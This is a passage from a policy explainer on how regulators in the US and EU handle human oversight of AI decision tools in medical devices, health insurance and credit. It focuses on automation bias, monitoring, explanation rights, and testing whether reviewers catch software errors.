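The FDA mainly evaluates a device at one point in time, but software changes after release. A manufacturer can get approval for a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. For instance, it might plan to retrain a program on images from a new scanner and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 90%. The manufacturer can then make that change without a new application.

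Manufacturers also have to report injuries and certain malfunctions. This works for a pump that stops, but badly when a doctor accepts wrong advice. If a program misses a cancer and the radiologist agrees with it, nobody reports an error at the time, and when the cancer appears two years later, perhaps nobody connects it with the software. The reports are therefore likely to omit many of the errors most relevant to deference.

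In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider the risk that users will misinterpret a program's results. If the program's safety depends on monitoring by the hospital, the manufacturer should also explain how to do it. The agency was still working on a final version in April 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use.

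In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, for example by having independent clinicians review a sample of its answers. This is the paper's most contested proposal. Innolitics strongly supports it, arguing that a pre-release study covers one version of a product and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything.

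Monitoring would catch some problems that no earlier study could predict, but only if the sample is large enough. Suppose an update doubles a program's error rate from 2% to 4%. Clinicians who check 100 answers should expect four mistakes instead of two, but 43% of the time they would find three or fewer. With 1,000 answers they should expect 40 instead of 20, which is hard to miss, but some patients would receive wrong advice while the clinicians gathered that many answers. When the FDA refused the radiology petition, it cited the limits of monitoring as one reason to keep review before release, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

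The clinicians could also use such a sample to measure deference with little extra work, by recording what the treating doctor did with each wrong answer.

SR 26-2 recommends that banks keep comparing a model's estimates with outcomes, because customers and markets change. California law requires periodic reviews of the accuracy of health insurers' AI tools, and Texas law lets the insurance commissioner inspect insurers' automated systems at any time, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). These rules could expose a bad tool, but auditing the tool alone doesn't show whether an insurer's doctors catch its errors.

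### Human review

Of these safety rules, the EU AI Act addresses deference most directly. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something goes wrong, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

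Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before first using certain systems, banks and insurers must also assess how those systems could affect people's rights and describe how human oversight will work.

In the sectors covered here, the high-risk list includes:

- software that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except to detect fraud;
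- software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance; and
- medical devices containing AI, if they need an outside body's assessment before sale.

The first two categories don't cover car or home insurance, loans to companies, or trading. "Risk assessment and pricing" also doesn't clearly cover software that private health insurers use to decide claims, such as nH Predict.

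The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so some lenders may have a reason to keep an old model.

Article 14 requires that people be able to catch a system's errors and, unlike most rules, also requires designers to consider why people might miss them. But it sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch, and it doesn't explicitly require testing them with wrong recommendations. A lender could probably comply by training its staff about automation bias and giving them a clear way to override the score. The training trial in Pakistan suggests that this might not be enough.

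US rules on health coverage mostly specify who has to decide. Since 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers have not been allowed to decide that care is medically unnecessary with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional has to review any denial on those grounds. States have added their own rules:

- Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make such denials and doesn't let insurers rely solely on an automated process.
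- Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base the decision on the patient's own history and circumstances.
- Washington requires insurers to apply AI tools fairly and without discrimination.

By April 2026 only nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to a KFF count reported by Digital Health Insights. Most of these laws cover judgements about medical necessity and may not apply when an insurer says that a plan excludes the service. Because of ERISA, the laws also generally don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with employer health insurance.

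A doctor who signs a denial after 1.2 seconds could satisfy a rule that only requires a licensed clinician to decide. A rule that requires individual circumstances to be considered is harder to satisfy that way, because a regulator can ask which parts of the file the doctor opened. But neither rule requires an insurer to find out how often its doctors correct a wrong recommendation. Nor does the promise insurers made in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical questions.

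For insurance more generally, NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. It covers pricing, claims and fraud detection in every kind of insurance that states regulate. Under it, insurers should have written policies for AI, and regulators can ask for their tests and audits of AI, including software from outside suppliers. The bulletin explains how existing law applies, and it creates few new duties. Colorado's pricing law, by contrast, specifically addresses discrimination in insurers' data and models.

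Under the bulletin, an insurer can consider how far people are involved in the final decision when it chooses how strict its controls should be. This makes sense if those people catch mistakes, but if they don't, an insurer could use their presence to justify weaker controls on the software, as Green warned.

State laws may not last in their current form. The Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules makes US companies less competitive. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department group to challenge such laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order alone can't override a state law. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Overriding the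 state laws without replacing them would therefore leave many patients with only general rules on fair review.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

A borrower who is refused a loan knows things the loan officer doesn't, such as whether a missed payment on the credit report belongs to someone else with the same name. An explanation of the refusal lets the borrower check the decision, and the borrower has a stronger reason to look for mistakes than an employee with a quota does.

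Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, or that they can ask why. Lenders normally have to send this notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

With a scorecard, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who narrowly passed. The applicant in the earlier example had 575 points and would be refused at a cutoff of 585. Suppose that people just above the cutoff averaged 35 points for missed payments and 25 for their use of credit limits. This applicant got 15 and 20, and did at least as well on everything else. The missed payment is therefore the main reason for the refusal, followed by the use of credit limits.

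Ranking the reasons is harder when a model weighs each entry differently depending on the others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law for many lenders, said in 2022 that a lender can't avoid giving specific reasons by using a model too complex to explain. The bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents on various subjects, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the act itself, so only Congress can remove it.

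In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. For years it was unclear whether this covered a credit bureau that gives a bank a score, since the bank makes the final decision. The question reached the EU's Court of Justice after a German woman was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, about the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculates scores but kept the details secret.

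The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's action on the loan counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain the score, which the bank couldn't do.

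Of all these rules, this one depends most on what the human reviewer does. A bank employee's signature doesn't settle whether the decision was automated, because the employee may have just followed the score. The ruling doesn't require lenders to measure how far employees defer to the score, and courts could easily measure it badly. The rate at which employees agree with the score isn't enough to show either deference or independent judgement, but a borrower might cite a high rate as proof of deference, or a bank a low one as proof of independence.

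Automated decisions remain legal in the EU when, for instance, they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated lending easier to justify without changing the test for what counts as an automated decision.

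In February 2025 the court clarified the right to an explanation in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The company has to explain which personal data it used and how, in a way the customer can understand. A formula alone isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

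A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. It doesn't cover mortgages or require lenders to show that their reviewers correct mistakes. A reviewer who sees only the original score has little information for judging whether it is wrong.

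Patients are generally told less. Utah requires health insurers to disclose that they use AI in coverage reviews, but a patient who knows that software played a part still doesn't know which fact it got wrong. US employer health plans, however, must give specific reasons for a denial. Even a good explanation helps only patients who act on it, and few appeal.

### Lighter or stricter rules

Companies and their advisers make a serious case for lighter rules, arguing that delays can harm patients who would have benefited from a product and that expensive studies favour large companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports matching the evidence required to the risk, but warns that a badly designed framework could delay access and discourage investment.

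According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants software that academic medical centres build for their own use to be regulated, but under different rules from commercial devices. A hospital that uses its own software can see its patients' results and correct mistakes quickly, but it may be reluctant to look for faults in something it has paid to build.

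The main argument for stricter rules is that little is known about many products before doctors use them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the radiology petition partly because developers have trained most imaging models on past data and few have run trials that follow new patients. The petition would also have let entirely new kinds of products skip review. Lighter testing is easier to defend when mistakes are noticed quickly and do little harm, and neither is true of a missed cancer or a wrongly refused nursing stay.

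Regulators could also change the kind of information they require rather than the amount. If a company relies on human review to make a system safe, they could require it to report what share of the system's mistakes its reviewers correct and what share of its correct advice they reject. For example, an insurer could give 20 reviewers ten past cases each, half with wrong recommendations. At five minutes a case, each reviewer would need 50 minutes. With 100 wrong recommendations in total, the insurer could estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points.

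Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags during ordinary shifts. An insurer or a bank could similarly mix invented files into a day's work. Hospitals would have to take more care to keep planted errors from reaching patients.

A stronger objection is that plaintiffs could use the results against the company. If an insurer found that its doctors caught only one mistake in ten, that finding would be strong evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators might have to limit how plaintiffs can use such tests, at least for companies that act on the results, because otherwise the safest legal choice would be never to test voluntarily.
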